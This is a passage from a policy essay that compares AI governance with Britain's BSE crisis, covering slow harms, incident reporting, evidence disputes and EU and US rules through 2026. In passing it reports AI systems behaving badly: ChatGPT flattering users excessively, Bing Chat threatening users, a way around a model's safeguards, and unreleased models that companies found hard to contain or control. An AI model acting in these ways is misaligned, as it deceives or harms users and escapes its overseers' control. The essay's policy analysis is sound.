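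Real growth has been somewhat slower. ChatGPT's weekly users rose eightfold, from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI. The ratio falls as growth slows, and falls further if people who stop using the product later return. Developers also replace their models every few months, so someone who has used the product for two years has used several models, and the harm may come from one that no longer exists.

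Unlike BSE, the slow effects of AI on people can often be prevented or reversed after exposure. A calf that ate enough infected feed in 1988 would develop BSE if it lived long enough, whatever the farmer did next. But a user who stops after three months may never come to harm, and a doctor whose observational skills have weakened can practise. Even a late control therefore does a lot of good for slow effects on people, and the first lesson of BSE applies less strictly to them than to open weights. It still applies to effects that people cannot easily reverse, such as years of schooling in which a child learned less.

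### The reply that faults show up fast

Most AI failures do visible harm at once, as when a chatbot invents a legal case or a self-driving car hits a cyclist. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update four days after the release started. Applying rules designed for a five-year incubation period to such faults would slow useful products for little gain.

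In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from some weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. His reason was that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A flaw in a program is only one step in an attack, and defenders use AI as well. By 30 October he was less confident, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". He still expected people to muddle through, at considerable expense.

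Lambert's original argument shows how hard it is to judge a released model's harms early. A month without disaster was decent evidence against the prediction of immediate disaster, but not against a rise in attacks that would take several months to organise. The October evidence doesn't settle the question either, since a wave of disclosures may mean that defenders are finding flaws faster. The Firefox experiment shows that patching has limits, because the published fix revealed the flaw.

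The flattery episode also has a weakness as an example of quick correction. The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests and its trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The public noticed the fault because it was extreme. A model that flattered people slightly too much might have drawn few complaints and could have stayed in use for a year.

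The reply therefore holds for harms visible in a single case, from models the developer still controls. It does not hold for copied weights or recorded messages, where people may see the problem but be unable to undo it, or for small shifts across many users.

### What incident reports catch and miss

Incident databases are AI's nearest equivalent to the count of cows sick with BSE. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers build largely from news reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a count cannot measure risk. The count depends on how often harm occurs per use, how many people use the system, and how likely anyone is to report what happened. If reports double while use quadruples, each use may have become safer. Epidemiologists had the same problem estimating BSE infections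 from reported cases alone.

Self-driving cars allow a rare check on the Incident Database, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the distance driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the database, which listed 75 incidents over more than ten years. It had no incidents in 57% of months, and its reports followed events by 170 days on average. The database alone was not enough for statistical models to estimate the risk reliably. The researchers propose that panels of experts combine it with other evidence and place each kind of harm in one of six phases, starting with "no evidenced occurrence". They warn that a harm may be in this first phase only because nobody has detected it. MAFF treated the human risk of BSE as negligible for ten years while it was in this phase.

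The denominator is much harder to find for other harms. To estimate how many people use deepfake tools, the same team had to use the number of programmers who had bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Four days after the Incident Database published an informal blog post about deepfake fraud, the Guardian called it a "study" in a headline, which suggests that journalists had few better sources.

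Reporting duties improve on this by making companies disclose what they know. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten if someone has died. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of its weights.

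Such duties would catch a break-in, a dangerous malfunction or a death that someone connects with a model. They depend on a distinct event that somebody can link to a system. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, notes that people mostly learn about incidents from journalists, social media and lawsuits. The experts disagreed on whether a diffuse harm with no single cause should count as an incident. They also found that investigators often cannot establish which model was involved or how someone had modified it.

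A reporting duty could miss a slow harm completely. Suppose 10% of young people become depressed in a given year, and heavy use of some chatbot raises this to 10.5%. Among ten million young heavy users, that is 50,000 extra cases a year. No doctor could tell which cases were the extra ones, no company would have an incident to report, and the database would stay empty. The eighth lesson of BSE, that waiting for reports of harm misses slow harm, applies to AI almost unchanged.

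### Looking for a predicted pattern

An AI counterpart to the CJD Surveillance Unit could look for slow harms before anyone reports them. It could not watch for everything, so it would have to start from specific predictions. Existing research suggests some, such as falling detection rates among doctors who routinely use AI, weaker exam results among students who practise with it, and growing dependence among heavy users of companion chatbots.

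Ten cases were enough to identify vCJD because the pattern of brain damage it caused was new. Depression and poor exam results are common, so an AI unit would need many more cases to detect a change in their frequency. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 10.5% by the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 59,000 people in each group. Only national health and school records, or AI companies' own data, cover that many people.

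Exposure would be easier to measure than it was for CJD, because AI companies log which model each person used and when. Combining these logs with medical records would be intrusive, but the unit would need only the dates, hours of use and model version, not the conversations. It would also need the power to publish without the company's consent and a legal right to the logs, since a company has little reason to volunteer data that might show its product does harm.

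A comparison group is the most urgent requirement, because people who don't use AI are becoming fewer and less typical. Researchers also can't easily compare countries, as they did with CJD, because few countries now have little exposure to AI. Developers could create a comparison group by withholding a new feature from a randomly chosen tenth of users for six months. They already run such experiments to learn what keeps people using a product, and they could follow both groups for years to see how the product affected them.

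## 2023 to 2026: making AI rules before harm is proved

A study that follows chatbot users for years will produce results only after most of the exposure has happened. Governments therefore have to choose AI rules on incomplete evidence, as MacGregor did with BSE rules in the spring of 1988.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts advised on the report, which does not recommend a policy.

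### The dispute over evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before making any rules can stop the evidence from appearing. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the fault but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could learn little from it.

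Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. Limited understanding may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban. But it is a reason to hurry with process rules such as registration, independent risk assessment and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence. In February 2025, they found that nine of their fifteen proposed process measures were fully in place in the EU and one in the United States.

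They also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies asked for more research to delay regulation. This is a fair warning about motives, but they chose cases in which the hazard proved real, so their examples cannot show how often a request for more evidence was justified.

Casper and colleagues criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, which argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. They also objected that five of the seventeen had business interests that the article did not disclose. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) restated their case in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, arguing that science should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but they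 differ over whether a government should restrict a model before the evidence against it is strong.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, forbids every option, because doing nothing may also cause harm. For example, it would have forbidden Anthropic both to release Mythos Preview and to hold it back, as the company did. Attackers might have used the model if it had been released, but organisations without it had to look for their own security flaws with weaker tools. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments consider the cost of guarding against them.

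Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, come closer to the strong version. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, partly because experts generally agree that this risk is above zero. Few technologies would pass a test of zero risk. The EU's lower court also ruled in 2002 that a purely hypothetical risk does not justify precaution. Their argument is more persuasive where it relies on irreversible harm.

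Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society can withstand and repair damage, whatever caused it. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup has some protection against an attack, whichever AI model the attacker uses, and doesn't have to predict the model in advance. BSE shows the limit of this approach. The blood services made transfusions safer by removing white cells, but no such measure could help people who had already eaten infected beef.

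### The price of acting early and of waiting

Suppose a rule costs £1 million a year and would prevent all the damage from a suspected hazard, which would be £10 million a year if the hazard were real. Proof will take three years. Acting now costs £3 million whether or not the hazard is real, while waiting costs £30 million if it is. The government should therefore act if it thinks the chance that the hazard is real is above 10%. A longer wait for proof would not change this threshold, because both costs would rise in proportion.

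If the damage doubles every year as people adopt the technology, three years of waiting cost £70 million, and the break-even chance falls to about 4%. If the government instead needs two more years to repeal the rule after researchers have cleared the technology, the break-even chance in the original example rises to about 16%.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) stress that harms can grow. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least. Bengio and colleagues warn that early rules can become entrenched, a risk governments can reduce by making rules easy to review and withdraw.

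### What triggers each rule

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The National Law Review notes that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

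California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the New York legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after securing changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

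On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order telling national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to need review. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

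Congress has passed no equivalent law. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The Next Web described its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The table compares these rules. The operations in the second column are the calculations that a developer's computers perform to train a model.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must show what | Can it stop a release on suspicion? |
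|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The company must show that it has assessed and reduced possible risks | Partly, after an evaluation |
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The company publishes its safety plan, and the state must prove a breach | No |
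| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | No |
| US framework, June 2026 | The classified test of hacking ability | The company volunteers its model | Only if the company cooperates |
| US export controls, June 2026 | A decision by the Commerce Department | The company must persuade the department to relent | Yes |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | The government must convince a court | Only if the court finds the danger imminent |

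### Acting on a suspicion

The seventh lesson of BSE was that uncertainty can justify action and that the law must allow it. The EU comes closest to applying this lesson carefully, because its AI Act requires more evidence for more intrusive measures. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk. The Office can then evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code, under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

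From the start, Article 55 requires the company to look for possible systemic risks and reduce them. A company that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The evidence about beef in early 1988 would have met the EU's later test for precaution in food law, and it would probably have been enough for the scientific panel to issue an alert. A hidden trait that nobody has thought to test for would be harder to describe as a concrete, identifiable risk. Speed is another weakness, since the Act does not require approval before release and no case has yet tested how long the full procedure takes.

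California's law produces information but leaves the release decision to the company. Casper and colleagues would regard that as the right starting point, and it suits models that a developer can still correct or withdraw. With open weights, evidence that emerges after release comes too late to stop the exposure, so a state with only process rules can do little more than monitor the results.

Anthropic's leaked bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That test works for a model that could help someone attack a power grid next week, but it works poorly for slow harms. In 1988 no minister could have shown a court that deaths from beef were imminent, because the first known victim did not die until 1995.

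Much would depend on how the bill defined "imminent". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that a hazardous-waste law could cover a threat that exists now even if its effects appear later. On that reading, a minister in 1988 could have argued that BSE was already a threat because beef from infected cattle was on sale. Anthropic has said it will rewrite some of the bill's wording on state laws, and safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

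In June, the Commerce Department acted quickly on a suspicion. It barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It reports that Amazon had apparently told the government about a way around the model's safeguards, and that the decision was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold.

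The legal basis was also weak. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the department had to treat it as an export when foreigners could potentially access answers the model had not yet written, although its own export bureau had said that potential access does not count. In May 2025, the government had scrapped the only classification that would have covered model weights.

The department lifted the restriction on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, or there may have been little to fix. The 1988 feed ban was a better example of acting on suspicion, because the government published its terms and originally gave it an end date.

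On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice.

The June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed it without a statute, because the courts would have blocked it. The United States therefore seems to have the problem the Phillips Inquiry found in British law, where ministers had to deal with a new hazard using powers Parliament had written for old ones. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights sees some promise in the order,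 because a proper licensing law would need a government test of dangerous ability.

### What precaution costs

Delaying a model deprives people of whatever it would have done for them. Stratfor warns that American limits on release may slow innovation and help Chinese competitors, which could move users to models with weaker safeguards. Nobody has measured these losses for the June restrictions. They are likely to be larger for a general-purpose model than for a single product, because one model serves programmers, doctors and people who fix software flaws.

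Precautionary rules can also protect the largest companies from competition. If compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of a company's size, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same cost would be less than 2%. This threshold helps smaller companies compete, but they can also publish the weights of a dangerous model.

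A rule may also depend on a mistaken idea of how harm arises, as the feed ban did. AI laws rely heavily on training compute, which Article 51 of the EU Act treats as a sign of dangerous capabilities. Developers can now improve a finished model by letting it use more compute when it answers, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and this does not count as training.

Most techniques in Davidson's review improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. An improvement equivalent to five times the compute could make a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold of 10²⁵, perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. The Commission can designate such a model individually, and it says the threshold is under review.

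Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules by arguing that a mistake only gives some companies extra paperwork. That is true when a harmless model exceeds the threshold, but it is more serious when a dangerous model falls below it and its developer has to file nothing. Safety plans can also give false reassurance, as the offal ban did, if a regulator collects them and nobody checks them.

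Europe's postponement of its high-risk AI rules shows how hard it is to correct a rule once it exists. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the rules demand too much and that the Omnibus delayed them without fixing them. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready. That is a defensible reason if the EU uses the time to finish the standards, because MAFF brought in its feed ban without a test and spent seven years looking for one.

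### Reviewing the rules

None of these rules expires automatically. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four years is a long time in AI; ChatGPT opened to the public only four years ago. The Commission can change the compute threshold sooner, without a new act of Parliament.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, although only the legislature can adopt them. A new office in New York will report annually. Any president can revoke the federal order, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI, but this is a cruder remedy because a new government can discard rules whether or not they are useful.

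Kolt and colleagues note that the review provisions in leading AI frameworks do not state what information should lead to a change. They think this may be sensible, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. The BSE case suggests that naming at least a few would help. If the feed ban had come with a commitment to investigate the mills once calves born after a certain date fell ill, officials would have found it harder to blame old feed. An AI law could similarly require regulators to lower a threshold if a model below it showed dangerous abilities on a specified test.

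### Openness about risk

The sixth lesson was to tell enforcers and the public the reasons for a rule and the uncertainty behind it. Most British officials believed that beef was safe, and they passed on a simplified version of that belief. The mood inside AI companies appears very different.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

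The engineers' doubts are a good reason for someone independent to examine the test results, which these employees have seen and the public has not. Their fears do not prove that a model is dangerous, just as officials eating beef did not prove that it was safe. The word "many" also does not show what proportion of employees are worried, and people who fear a technology have more reason to talk to a reporter than their contented colleagues do.

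The difference favours AI in one respect, because engineers who fear a model have a reason to take its safeguards seriously, whereas abattoir inspectors who thought the offal rules were only for show had little reason to apply them carefully. The danger in AI is that outsiders cannot tell whether managers are listening to those engineers.

Companies also benefit from talking about AI's dangers. A warning that a model is too powerful to release advertises its power, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. Companies have less reason to publish specific failures. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice against putting product hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. Without a duty to keep records, a cautious company may therefore choose to learn less about its products' hazards.

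SB 53 addresses this by protecting certain employees who report a serious danger and by requiring the largest developers to give a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public does not see these summaries, but the office might be able to use them to check the doubts that Axios reported.

The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. No such law covers ministers in Britain or California. Gummer probably believed his claim that beef was "perfectly safe", but a court applying this rule might well have found it unreasonable, because his scientific advisers had told the government that a risk could not be ruled out.

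The US government has been much less open. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that it was still refusing.

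It is reasonable for the agencies to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. That does not justify hiding the passing score, the deadlines, who decides, or how a company can appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI struck a similar balance when they announced their cryptographic findings in December.

The secrecy harms the people the framework should protect, because users of a released model cannot know whether it passed the test, failed it or never took it. MAFF's 1987 embargo left private vets in a comparable position. Ministers did at least explain the offal ban in public, though they explained it badly.

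### Promoting and regulating AI

MAFF had to promote the food industry as well as protect the public, and there are similar double duties in AI. The European Commission's introductory page, *AI Act*, presents the law as part of a package meant to guarantee safety and strengthen "uptake, investment and innovation". The Commission also runs programmes to build a European AI industry. If a model had to be recalled, the Commission's AI Office would have to do it while other Commission staff might be encouraging businesses to use that model.

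In Britain, one minister is responsible for both AI and online safety, in a department that also promotes AI. The AI Security Institute, part of the same department, tests models but has no power to restrict them. CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. According to the James Madison Institute, CAISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, with the companies' agreement.

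The Commerce Department's June restrictions targeted one of the country's leading AI companies, which shows that such departments do not always favour their industries. Transformer suspected that the government might have wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The James Madison Institute fears that any government power to hold up models will become a political tool. A department with several aims can therefore be too harsh as well as too lenient, and outsiders who do not know its reasons cannot tell which aim prevailed.

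Britain eventually gave food safety to an independent agency, and some American states have made a similar choice for AI. In California, AI incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, and New York is putting its new AI office in its financial regulator. Neither body exists to promote AI, but both began with little expertise in it. The AI Act requires the Commission's 2029 report to consider whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency, so the Commission will be judging whether to give up some of its own powers.
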